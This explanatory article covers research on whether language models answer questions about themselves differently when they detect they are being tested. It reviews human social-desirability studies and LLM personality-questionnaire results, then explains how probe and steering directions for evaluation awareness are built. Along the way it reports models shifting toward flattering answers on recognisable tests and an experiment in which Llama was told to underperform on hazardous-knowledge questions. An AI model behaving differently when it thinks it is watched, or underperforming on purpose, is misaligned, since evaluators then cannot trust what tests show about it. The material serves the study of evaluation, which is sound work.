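# Suppressing a model's internal sense of being tested to check whether its self-reports depend on the audience

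## What the test tries to separate

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about their own values, traits and likely behaviour. Researchers usually ask these questions during a test. Models have internal signals that distinguish tests from ordinary use, so being tested may affect their answers. Suppressing evaluation awareness is a proposed way to check for this. A researcher finds the internal signal associated with being tested, weakens it, and asks the same questions again.

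Suppose a researcher gives a model a standard personality questionnaire, and the model rates itself near the top of the scale for agreeableness (warmth, trust, readiness to cooperate). The model might describe itself this way to anyone who asks, or only when a prompt looks like an assessment, just as job applicants may overstate their enthusiasm for teamwork in an interview. The score would be the same in either case, so more questions of the same kind will not distinguish the two.

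Here, a self-report is a model's answer to a question about its own values, traits, states or likely behaviour. It is audience-contingent if it changes with who the model thinks is reading or judging it, and a stable self-description if it doesn't. A stable self-description can still be false, as when a model that makes arithmetic errors tells every audience that it never does.

### Two sources of flattering answers

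The human version of this problem is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. Psychologists have worried about it since at least the early 1930s. Several questionnaires were meant to measure it, but the psychologist Delroy Paulhus argued that they mixed two different things. In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, Paulhus (1984) analyzed the common scales using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measures whose scores rise and fall together, and found two main factors.

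He interpreted one as impression management, which is favourable self-description aimed at an audience. He interpreted the other as self-deception, which is favourable self-description that the respondent believes. Later work calls this self-deceptive enhancement. A man who tells an interviewer that he is never late, knowing this is false, is managing an impression. If he believes it, he is deceiving himself, and he would write the same thing in his diary. So impression management should weaken when the respondent thinks the audience has gone, while self-deceptive enhancement should persist.

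Paulhus built the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR) to score the two components separately, with 20 items for each. *Socially desirable responding and sexuality self-reports* (Meston, Heiman and colleagues, 1998), which Paulhus co-wrote, gives "I never regret my decisions" as an example of a self-deceptive enhancement item and "I sometimes tell lies if I have to" as an example of an impression management item. Disagreeing with the second is the flattering answer. Respondents rate each item from 1 (not true) to 7 (very true). After reversing the ratings for items where disagreement is the flattering answer, the scorer gives one point for each 6 or 7 and none for lower ratings. The threshold is deliberately strict because plenty of people seldom regret a decision, and only an exaggerated answer should earn the point.

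According to Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding*, the latest versions of this scheme also divide each component by content, into agentic claims (roughly, about being strong and capable) and communal claims (about being good to others). A high agreeableness score is a communal claim, and a respondent who inflates communal claims may not inflate agentic ones.

A high impression management score on the BIDR doesn't prove that someone is faking, because the person may simply not lie or steal. Meston and colleagues gave the inventory to 504 students under anonymous conditions, where the motive to fake ought to be low. Paulhus had already suggested that the impression management scale may measure conventionality instead in such conditions. Meston's group found small correlations between the BIDR scores and what students reported about their sexual lives. After they adjusted for personality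 and social conservatism, the correlations with self-deceptive enhancement disappeared, but more than half of those with impression management remained. They took this as modest support for some bias even under anonymity. *Impression management in daily life* tests another interpretation, that the scale measures a form of self-control directed at other people. Because the meaning of a high score is still disputed, better evidence comes from experiments that keep the questions the same and change the audience.

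### Changing the audience and keeping the question

If two groups answer identical questions and differ only in who they think will see the answers, any difference in their answers must come from that belief. Paulhus used this design to compare anonymous with public answering. Scores rose the most under public answering on the scales that had loaded most heavily on impression management. He recommended that researchers correct personality self-reports for impression management but not for self-deception.

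The division is less clean than this suggests. Guenole, Brown and Lim had 516 people complete the BIDR once honestly and once under instructions to fake, and scores on both components were higher when people faked. The result shows that people can deliberately give answers that raise their self-deceptive enhancement scores when they have a reason to. It does not show that an ordinary audience has this effect, because an instruction to fake is much stronger pressure than the presence of a reader.

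Anonymity removes the audience, but another technique keeps the audience and persuades people that they can't fool it. In *The Bogus Pipeline*, Jones and Sigall (1971) proposed convincing people that a machine could measure their true attitudes, then asking them to predict its readings. They assumed that nobody wants a machine's reading to contradict their answer.

In one version of the procedure, a volunteer filled in a short questionnaire on harmless topics, and an accomplice secretly copied the answers. The experimenter then attached electrodes to the volunteer's forearms and read the same items aloud, while the accomplice, working from the next room, moved a needle to match the earlier answers. The experimenter also invited the volunteer to try to fool the machine on one item. Once the volunteer believed the machine worked, the experimenter covered the meter and asked the volunteer to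 predict its readings on the questions that mattered to the study.

Sigall and Page used this set-up with 60 white American men, who rated how well various traits fitted either "Americans" or "Negroes", the term then in use, on a scale from −3 (uncharacteristic) to 3 (characteristic). For Black Americans, "lazy" averaged −0.73 among men who gave ordinary ratings and 0.60 among men who were predicting the machine's reading. For Americans, "honest" averaged −0.27 in ordinary ratings and 0.60 with the machine, so the machine did not simply make people harsher.

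Alexander and Fisher (2003), in *Truth and Consequences*, later assigned 201 students at random to fill in a sex questionnaire under one of three conditions. The exposed group sat with the door open and expected to hand their answers to a fellow student. The anonymous group answered behind a closed door and dropped the form in a locked box. The third group answered while attached to a fake lie detector. All of them also completed a 19-item social desirability scale, on which a higher score means denying more ordinary failings. The averages were 8.3 for the exposed group, 7.0 for the anonymous group and 5.6 for the lie detector group. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is about nine tenths of a standard deviation, which is large given that every group answered the same questions. The scale was a short form of the Marlowe-Crowne, which draws on both of Paulhus's components, so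 the scores don't show how much of the drop was impression management.

Only some of the answers about sex changed. Women reported more masturbation and more exposure to erotica when they were anonymous or attached to the lie detector than when a peer might read the form. Men's answers to the same items did not change significantly, and neither did anyone's scores on a general scale of sexual attitudes. The reported number of sexual partners followed the expected pattern, but not reliably. Fisher found something similar in later work. Ohio State University's *Men women lie about sex to match gender expectations* reports that the lie detector changed answers about sexual behaviour but not about other gender-typed behaviour. This selectivity makes the audience explanation more convincing, because a general disturbance, such as nerves about the electrodes, would probably have affected more of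 the answers.

Alexander and Fisher also controlled for that disturbance. They wired the anonymous group to the same machine during an unrelated task, so both groups were handled and attached to equipment. Only the group that answered the sex questionnaire while attached to the machine had reason to think the machine could check those answers.

*Twenty years of bogus pipeline research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) pooled 31 studies and found that, on average, people reliably gave less socially desirable answers under the procedure. The effect was larger when the instructions required people to guess the machine's output. *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity of Self-Reported Cigarette Smoking* (Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley) found that more people admitted to frequent smoking under the procedure than on a questionnaire alone.

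It is harder to tell whether the changed answers are truer. Jones and Sigall considered three explanations for their results and could not choose between them. People might be telling the truth because they fear detection. They might be unsure of their own attitudes and prefer to admit too much prejudice, because it would be more embarrassing to claim tolerance and turn out to be prejudiced. Or the electrodes might turn their attention to gut feelings, so that they honestly answer a slightly different question. Roese and Jamieson were more confident and concluded that the procedure does move self-reports toward the truth. That seems right on average, but the third explanation is hard to rule out for any single answer. A similar explanation could apply to a language model, since an intervention may change how the model interprets the question.

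### Signals inside a model

A researcher could try the anonymity experiment on a model by writing "nobody will read this" at the top of the prompt. But people rarely write that in ordinary use, so the model may take it as another sign that it is being tested. The researcher can instead leave the prompt as it is and change what happens inside the model.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is verbalized when the model writes it in its output, for instance by noting in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. It is unverbalized when it affects the model's processing but does not appear in the text, so someone who reads only the transcript will miss it.

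A language model is a transformer, a network that passes text through a stack of layers. For each piece of text, it keeps a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. This vector is called the residual stream, and the numbers in it at a given moment are called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across those numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. If a direction corresponds to a concept, activations further along it carry more of that concept.

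An evaluation-awareness direction is meant to separate test-like contexts from deployment-like ones, where deployment means ordinary use by real users. Researchers often derive it from a contrastive pair, two prompts that differ in one idea, such as "AI evaluator" and "real user". They run the model on both prompts and subtract one set of activations from the other. If the prompts differ only in that idea, the difference in activations should reflect it.

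A direction can be used to read a model's activations or to change them. A probe is a simple readout, usually linear, that scores activations for a concept without affecting the model's behaviour. For example, a probe for the sense of being tested might give a high score to an exam-style prompt and a low one to a request for help with a birthday card. Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering toward the concept strengthens the signal, and suppression means steering away from the concept.

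Researchers can also get directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to break activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at a time. Each part has its own direction, called an SAE feature, which people label after looking at the texts that activate it most. A researcher using a contrastive pair starts with a concept and looks for its direction, whereas an SAE supplies the directions first, and the labels people then give them are judgements that can be wrong.

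### The proposed test

With these tools, the test has three steps:

1. Ask. Put a set of questions about values and traits to the model and record its answers.
2. Suppress. Steer the model away from the evaluation-awareness direction, leaving the prompt unchanged.
3. Ask again. Put the same questions to the steered model and compare.

In an invented example, if the model rated its agreeableness at 4.7 out of 5 in step one and 3.9 in step three, the drop might mean that its self-report depends on the audience. If the rating stayed at 4.7, that would be some evidence of a stable self-description. In practice, a researcher would ask many times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. One advantage over the human experiments is that the same model can answer in both conditions with no memory of its earlier answers, whereas a person who fills in a questionnaire twice may remember the first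 time.

This reading of the comparison depends on two claims, one of which is that the direction represents the model's sense of an audience. A direction that separates tests from ordinary use might only track multiple-choice formatting or an artificial tone, not who is watching. Even a direction that does represent an audience covers only one kind, the evaluator. An anonymous human respondent has no identifiable reader to please, but a model that no longer registers an evaluator may still respond as if to a user, who is also an audience.

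The other claim is that removing the direction leaves the rest of the model intact. A student who answers behind a closed door has the same memory and grasp of the questions as before. Steering, however, alters the computation that produces the answer, and it could make the model vaguer, more compliant or worse at following a rating scale. A lower agreeableness score might then have nothing to do with audiences. Researchers can check for this by applying, at comparable strength, a control direction that lacks the intended meaning. Wiring up the anonymous group served the same purpose in Alexander and Fisher's study.

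The term "audience-contingent" describes how answers vary, without implying intent or inner experience. Paulhus's labels imply more, since psychologists use "impression management" for a conscious process, and "self-deceptive enhancement" requires a respondent who believes something about himself. A model's answers could shift with the apparent audience without any aim of impressing the assessor. People under assessment tend to describe themselves favorably, and a model trained on their writing might reproduce the habit whenever a prompt resembles an assessment.

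## How models describe themselves when they can tell they are being tested

Suppressing a model's sense of being tested is only worthwhile if that sense affects what the model says about itself. Researchers first studied whether it does by giving models questionnaires that psychologists give people.

Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave the BIDR to GPT-3.5, then the standard model behind ChatGPT, in several sessions over about six weeks. Its impression management scores were high compared with human norms, and its self-deception scores were low. In a person, Paulhus would interpret this pattern as presenting oneself favorably to an audience. But GPT-3.5 answered only after Speed asked it to pretend that it was not an AI, and it sometimes explained that it had made up a persona with positive human traits, so the scores describe an invented person. They also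 varied a lot between sessions, and a chatbot built on a version of GPT-3.5 without the usual safeguards scored zero on impression management.

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, gave seven models a newer scale that scores agentic and communal claims separately from 1 to 7. People average 3.41 on the agentic half and 3.50 on the communal half. Meta's Llama 3 scored 4.60 and 5.25, both more than a standard deviation above the human average. OpenAI's GPT-4o was that far above average only on the agentic half, and the other five models were within the normal human range. The models were also answering as if they were human, and some were inconsistent. When GPT-4 repeated the full set of personality questionnaires five days later, its answers on seven of the 21 scales agreed with its earlier ones less often than expected by chance.

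Neither study could show whether the flattering answers depended on an audience, because neither varied the setting. Testing this would require asking the same questions in different contexts, as the anonymity experiments did.

### One question or twenty

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) used a 100-item questionnaire for the Big Five, the personality traits psychologists measure most often: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to worry and stress). People generally prefer to score high on the first four and low on neuroticism.

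The model rated each statement from 1 to 5. Each prompt contained from one to 20 statements and went into a new session, so the model could not see earlier prompts. A prompt with 20 statements about traits such as making friends easily looks more like a personality test than a prompt with only one.

GPT-4's scores moved in the flattering direction on every trait:

| Trait | One statement per prompt | Twenty per prompt | Shift in human standard deviations |
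|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to put an average person beyond nearly 90% of the population.

Salecha and colleagues also compared eight models using batches of one and ten questions. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.06 standard deviations, Llama 3's by 0.98, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62 and GPT-3.5's by 0.48. Llama 2's shifted least, by 0.18. Scores generally shifted more in larger and more recent models.

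The researchers tested whether the models recognised the survey by asking them where the questions came from. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for Google's PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. The researchers then told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey. Even with a single question in the prompt, this shifted its answers about as much as asking five questions at once.

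That last result is the most informative one in the study because it rules out some less interesting explanations for the batch effect. A model that answers twenty items in one reply can see its earlier answers, so it might settle into a consistent character and drift away from the middle of the scale. This can't happen when the model answers only one question, because it has no earlier answers to match.

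Another possible explanation is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. When the researchers reworded every item with a negation, so that agreeing would lower the trait score, the shift fell from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54. When they worded every item positively, it was 1.15. Acquiescence may explain part of the effect but not all of it. Paraphrasing the items made little difference, which counts against the idea that GPT-4 was reciting memorized answers. Changing the order of the questions or the temperature (a setting for how random the model's output is) also had little effect.

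Salecha and colleagues concluded that implicit awareness of assessment drives the bias. This seems plausible, but a model could recognize a questionnaire without registering that somebody is judging its answers. It might only be imitating how people fill in such inventories. It is also unclear whether the one-question scores are the candid ones. All five are within 0.64 points of the middle of the scale, so they might be noncommittal answers to a question without context.

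### Evidence from later models

The closest follow-up is *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026). O'Malley gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1, all released in 2024, screening questionnaires for anxiety, depression, drinking and general lifestyle. The models received the items either one at a time or all together, with 100 runs per condition. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, presenting the items together produced significantly healthier answers. On the depression questionnaire, where 27 is the worst score, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 when it received the items together. Both exceptions were on the drinking questionnaire, where GPT-4o's answers hardly changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when given all the items together.

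The prompts told the models to answer as a random member of the public, so these were not self-reports in the sense used here. The general population averages about 3 on the depression questionnaire, so GPT-4o mini's second score was more flattering but also much more realistic. Likewise, each of the other 13 significant shifts brought the model's average closer to the published population average. Instead of social desirability, the explanation may be that a model that recognises the questionnaire is better at guessing how an ordinary person would fill it in. O'Malley did not test the scores against these averages, because the prompts gave no age or sex for the imagined person.

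O'Malley also suggests that a longer prompt might push the model toward a formal clinical style, or that a mixture of items might pull its answers toward the middle of the scale. The study could not separate these effects from a response to being assessed, which O'Malley thinks is the better explanation, partly because of the single-question result from Salecha and colleagues. A better experiment would keep the length constant, perhaps by surrounding the items with neutral filler, and vary only whether the prompt looked like an assessment.

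More recent models still describe themselves in flattering terms. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.27 for agreeableness and 2.11 for neuroticism over 20 runs of a Big Five questionnaire, compared with human averages of 3.66 and 3.04. Like the early BIDR results, these scores come from one setting, so they don't show that GPT-5 answered this way because it was being tested.

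### Choosing between equally flattering statements

If models exaggerate their virtues on rating scales, one remedy is to change the scale. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tried this with nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families.

They first needed a way to measure the bias. They wrote 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and had each model answer as each persona twice. One prompt asked for honest answers, and the other asked the persona to give "a really good impression". The researchers estimated trait scores from the answers with item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer an underlying trait from a pattern of responses. For each trait, they took the difference between the two scores for every persona and calculated:

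effect size = average difference ÷ standard deviation of the differences

The researchers reversed the sign for neuroticism so that a positive number always meant a more flattering profile. With ordinary seven-point ratings, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the flattering direction.

In the new format, called graded forced choice, the tested model picks which of two statements fits it better and rates by how much. To build the pairs, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement was, from 1 to 9. In a check on 100 adjectives, these two models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. The researchers then chose 30 pairs of statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable, with an average gap of 0.03 points. One pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9. With this format,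 only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

The scores matched the personas' intended profiles less closely than ordinary ratings did, though most correlations were still at least 0.50. Some of the difference may come from using 30 answers instead of 60.

The format works for a reason that also limits what it can reveal. Suppose that a statement appeals to the model by an amount *u*, which depends on the trait, plus an amount *b* because agreeing with it looks good. A rating reflects *u* + *b*, so the desire to look good inflates it. A choice between two equally desirable statements reflects the difference between them:

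(*u*₁ + *b*) − (*u*₂ + *b*) = *u*₁ − *u*₂

Forced choice cancels *b*, the model's bias toward describing itself favourably, whether that bias is a response to evaluators or the result of training that shapes how the model describes itself to everyone. This makes forced choice a good way to get a cleaner personality score, but it also removes the bias that the suppression test is supposed to explain.

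Comparing the two versions of the instructions doesn't help to locate the source either. Both told the model that it was completing a personality questionnaire, so both gave it much the same reason to think it was being tested. As in the faking study by Guenole, Brown and Lim, the comparison shows that respondents can shift their answers when asked to. Okada and colleagues describe it as a controlled stress test, and it doesn't estimate how much models flatter themselves without being asked.

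### What self-reports say about behaviour

Even an unflattering self-report may be a poor guide to what a model does. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, then compared the answers with behaviour on tasks adapted from psychology:

- Risk-taking: the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them.
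- Social bias: it matched names associated with different social groups to positive or negative words.
- Honesty: it answered factual questions and stated its confidence, then reviewed its answer and stated its confidence again. The researchers scored whether confidence matched accuracy and whether the two confidence ratings agreed.
- Sycophancy: it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion, and could change its answer or keep it.

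Human research suggests which way each trait should relate to each task. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24% of these associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction expected from humans, when chance would give 50%. Larger models did somewhat better. Across all associations, significant or not, 68% went in the expected direction for GPT-4o and 82% for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

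Han and colleagues also instructed the models to be agreeable. The models then rated themselves much more agreeable, but they gave in to users' opinions about as often as before. In a regression that predicted from each measure whether the instructions were present, the coefficients were between 3.6 and 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness and between −0.05 and 0.32 for sycophancy, depending on the wording of the instructions.

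Human traits may be the wrong categories for a language model, so *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire based on how language models behave. Its scores still barely tracked human ratings of the same models. For one trait close to helpfulness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings from other language models but only at 0.18 with ratings from people. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) measured behaviour in scenarios derived from the questionnaire statements themselves, which match the questionnaire more closely than a card game does. Self-reports predicted behaviour poorly there too, across 25 models.

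A researcher would have to compare a model's self-reports with what it does to find out if they are accurate, whether or not suppression changes them.

Han and colleagues also compared six base models, trained only to predict text, with versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The trained versions described themselves as about 1.5 standard deviations more open, half a standard deviation more agreeable and one standard deviation less neurotic. Perhaps the flattery arises because this training teaches a model to describe itself as a pleasant assistant whoever is asking, in which case suppressing its sense of being tested should change little. But the questionnaires were easy to recognise as tests, so the training might instead have made the models more responsive to being tested. Salecha and colleagues' finding that newer models shift more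 is some reason to take the second possibility seriously.

### Telling a model who is watching

The easiest way to choose between these explanations is to change what the prompt says about the audience. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) found that mentioning an audience made models elaborate more, and mentioning monitoring made their vocabulary more varied. Those are effects on style, but the single-question experiment with GPT-4 shows that a statement about the setting can also change self-reports.

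If two prompts differ only in what they say about the audience, and the answers reliably differ, the self-report depends on that text. This is evidence against a stable self-description, provided that a neutral change in wording doesn't have the same effect. This needs checking because models are sensitive to trivial changes. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites earlier findings that questionnaire answers depend on the order and labelling of the options, and that answers to a welfare scale changed when researchers rephrased the items without changing their meaning.

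When the answers stay the same, the result is much harder to interpret, because the model may have a stable self-description or may not have believed the prompt. Alexander and Fisher's anonymous students could see the closed door and the locked box, but a model is given only a sentence and cannot check whether anyone will read its answer.

The questions themselves can reveal that a model is being tested, as can a promise that nobody is watching. In the Thematic Apperception Test, people make up stories about pictures, usually without knowing what the test measures. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) notes that a model may infer from the prompt that it is taking a psychological assessment and adjust its answers. If so, adding "this is not a test" after a page of personality items is unlikely to convince the model.

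Prompts that state the audience can therefore strengthen a model's impression of being tested more easily than they can remove it, because the claim that it is being tested is true and the questionnaire supports it. But if the model has already recognised the questionnaire as a test, telling it so may have little further effect. It would be more useful to compare it with a model that has no sense of being tested, but that condition is hard to create with a prompt.

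A statement about the audience can also work as an instruction. "Researchers will check your answers for honesty" indicates both that someone is watching and what kind of answer they want. If the model then reports more faults, it may be responding to the audience or following the implied instruction.

Steering suppresses the model's sense of being tested without adding a claim that the model could disbelieve or treat as a hint. Telling the model who its audience is remains useful alongside steering but can't replace it. *Don't Ask* also cites work showing that models represent test awareness internally and that researchers can read and alter that representation.

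## How a direction for being tested is found, and what it measures

A researcher who wants to suppress a model's sense of being tested first needs a direction that represents it. Finding a candidate takes a few prompts and simple arithmetic, but showing what the candidate represents is much harder.

### From pairs of prompts to a direction

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, give a typical version of the method. They used 16 contrastive pairs from an earlier steering study by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in a pair might include "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and the other "You are talking to a real user:", with the same task in both. The method has four steps:

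1. Write the pairs.
2. Run the model on every prompt and record its activations at one layer, at the last token. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. In each pair, subtract the "real user" activations from the "AI evaluator" activations, then average these differences over all the pairs.
4. Normalise the result, which means dividing it by its own length so that the direction has length 1.

Researchers often use the activations at the last token because only those can reflect the whole prompt. The activations at each earlier token can't reflect the text that comes after it.

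Write *a*(*x*) for the activations that prompt *x* produces, *tᵢ* for the evaluator prompt in pair *i*, *uᵢ* for the user prompt, and *n* for the number of pairs. The average difference *v* and the direction *d* are:

*v* = (1/*n*) × Σ [*a*(*tᵢ*) − *a*(*uᵢ*)]

*d* = *v* ÷ ‖*v*‖

Here ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To score a new prompt, the researcher projects its activations onto the direction. This means multiplying each activation by the matching entry of *d* and adding up the results:

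*s*(*x*) = *a*(*x*) · *d*

A higher score means the prompt looks more like a test. Heidari and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so in their paper a higher score means the prompt looks more like ordinary use.

Steering adds a scaled copy of the direction to the activations:

*a*′ = *a* + *α* × *m* × *d*

The number *m* is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, and *α* sets the steering strength. With the order of subtraction used here, a negative *α* suppresses the signal. The researcher can steer at every token of the prompt or only at the newest token as the model writes.

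Suppose, for illustration, that a layer had only two activations instead of thousands, and that a researcher wrote two pairs:

| Prompt | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1, evaluator | (6, 5) | 7.6 |
| Task 1, user | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Task 2, evaluator | (3, 6) | 6.6 |
| Task 2, user | (1, 1) | 1.4 |

The differences are (4, 3) and (2, 5), which average to (3, 4). That vector has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The first score is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.6, and the others are calculated the same way. The scores average 7.1 for the evaluator prompts and 2.1 for the user prompts.

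The researcher then gives the model a personality questionnaire, which produces activations of (5, 5) and a score of 7.0. Subtracting five times the direction, or (3, 4), leaves (2, 1) and lowers the score to 2.0, close to the average for user prompts. Anything at right angles to the direction stays the same. For example, the projection onto (0.8, −0.6) is 1 both before and after. Ideally, everything the model needs to understand and answer the questionnaire would lie at right angles to the direction, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

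Papers describe steering strength in different units, so comparing strengths across papers requires converting them first. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a strength of 1 equals the gap between the averages for the two kinds of prompt, so the shift in the example would be −1. In Heidari and colleagues' units, the same shift would be −0.5 if the average activation had length 10.

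The choice of token also matters. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that a fixed position often picked up padding or an end-of-text marker, so they had to choose the position separately for each model. A researcher may also measure a direction at one token and then add it at all of them. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* left out last-token directions partly because of this mismatch.

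### An early probing study

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, applied this approach to Llama 3.3 70B. In their simplest dataset, both prompts in a pair ask whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. One ends with the model choosing "Yes" and the other with it choosing "No". The researchers took the activations at the answer letter and balanced which letter stood for "Yes" so that the direction would not simply distinguish A from B.

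The study built directions from six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers, then used them to score prompts from part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels each prompt as testing or deployment. It measured success by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means no better than chance, and below 0.5 means that deployment prompts usually score higher. In the two-dimensional example, both evaluator prompts score higher than both user prompts, so the AUROC is 1.

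At their best layers, the six directions had AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.83. The yes-or-no direction reached 0.82, compared with 0.52 for a random direction, 0.58 for prompt length and 0.60 for a count of special characters. The researchers chose the layers using the same prompts, which probably raised the scores somewhat. The yes-or-no direction transferred best to other datasets. It classified 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in three deception tests as test-like, and 37% in a fourth, whose prompts were short and fairly realistic.

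A direction can separate prompts without affecting what the model does. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy at every strength they tried, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. They suggest that Llama's underperformance didn't depend on the representation their probes found. That seems reasonable, since the model could follow the explicit instruction to do badly without detecting a test.

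### Two other sources of directions

One alternative to writing contrastive pairs is to pick an SAE feature with a label about tests or evaluation and steer with its direction.

Nguyen and colleagues tried this on the same task with 15 features from an SAE that Goodfire had trained on Llama. Five had labels about underperformance, deception or evaluation, five concerned truthfulness and expertise, and five were unrelated controls. The best feature recovered about 25% of the lost accuracy, much more than the probe directions. But a feature labelled as Japanese emoticons and cutesy text recovered almost 22%. The researchers could not tell whether SAE steering had changed how the model understood its situation or had only added well-placed noise. A relevant label is therefore not enough to explain an effect, and *SteerCheck* (2026) examines which controls are needed to attribute an effect to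 a labelled direction.

Researchers can also find a direction using what a model writes. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps sometimes mention a possible test. Researchers collect activations from passages that mention one and passages that don't, then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier computes *w* · *a* + *b*, where *w* contains one weight for each activation and *b* is a constant. Like *v*, *w* is a vector, so researchers can normalise it and use it for steering. Nguyen and colleagues cite similar classifiers that Abdelnabi and Salem built for reasoning models in 2025.

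With this approach, the researcher doesn't have to guess which prompts the model will treat as tests. However, the classifier learns only from cases where the model puts its awareness of being tested into words, so its direction may represent writing about tests rather than silently recognising one. The classifier also needs enough of these examples, and some models rarely mention being tested.

### Whether the score predicts what a model writes

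Heidari and colleagues compared internal scores with written mentions of testing in six open models, whose weights anyone can download and inspect. The models came from the Qwen3, Olmo 3, Gemma 4 and Nemotron families and had between 7 and 49 billion parameters.

The researchers first checked whether their direction could separate 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 100 real conversations in a collection called WildChat. They repeated this with ten different samples. In every model, the direction had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions averaged about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.7 is modest, since it means that the direction misorders three in ten pairs made up of one prompt from each set. The two sets also differ in topic, style and length, but the direction came from pairs that held those things fixed, so there is no obvious reason it would pick up on them.

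At the last token, only Nemotron's earliest layers separated the MASK prompts from the real conversations. When the researchers averaged the scores over all tokens, the middle and late layers had AUROCs of about 0.3, which means the MASK prompts usually looked less test-like than the real conversations. On maths and trivia benchmarks the order was reversed. A researcher who subtracted such a direction to suppress the sense of being tested might therefore push some prompts toward the test-like side instead.

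GPT-5.4 rated each model's responses to 1,000 MASK prompts, three per prompt, for written mentions of being tested. The scale ran from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it thinks it is being tested). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0.

The internal scores barely predicted these ratings. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores have the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed, and 0 when the orders are unrelated. At every layer of every model, the correlation was between −0.19 and 0.19. In four of the six models, even the best layer did no better than the random-direction baseline.

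The correlations are weak partly because nearly all the ratings are tied at zero, which keeps even a perfect probe from producing a correlation close to 1. If a share *p* of the responses gets a rating above zero, and those ratings are all about the same, the highest possible rank correlation is roughly √(3*p*(1 − *p*)). That is about 0.41 for Olmo 3 32B, where 6.1% of responses scored above zero, and about 0.07 for Nemotron, where only 0.17% did. The observed correlations are still low for most of the models, but a correlation of 0.19 is weaker evidence against the probe than it first seems.

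The ratings also depend on what the judge counts. Heidari and colleagues used a looser prompt, which asked GPT-5.4 for a score from 0 to 100 and defined only the two ends of the scale. For the Olmo models with further training, 57% to 67% of responses scored above zero, compared with 3% to 6% with the earlier prompt. Most of the extra cases were reasoning about an assigned role, with no mention of a test. The internal scores predicted the new ratings no better than they predicted the old ones.

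### Steering toward a test, and away from one

Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models. Pushing them toward the test-like side raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. Qwen3 32B gave irregular results and sometimes returned empty responses.

So adding the direction can change what a model writes about being tested, even though the direction doesn't predict which responses will mention a test. But these interventions were large, since at a strength of 1 the added vector is as long as an average activation. Adding that much of the difference between "AI evaluator" and "real user" may make the model more likely to write about evaluation without making it represent its situation as a test.

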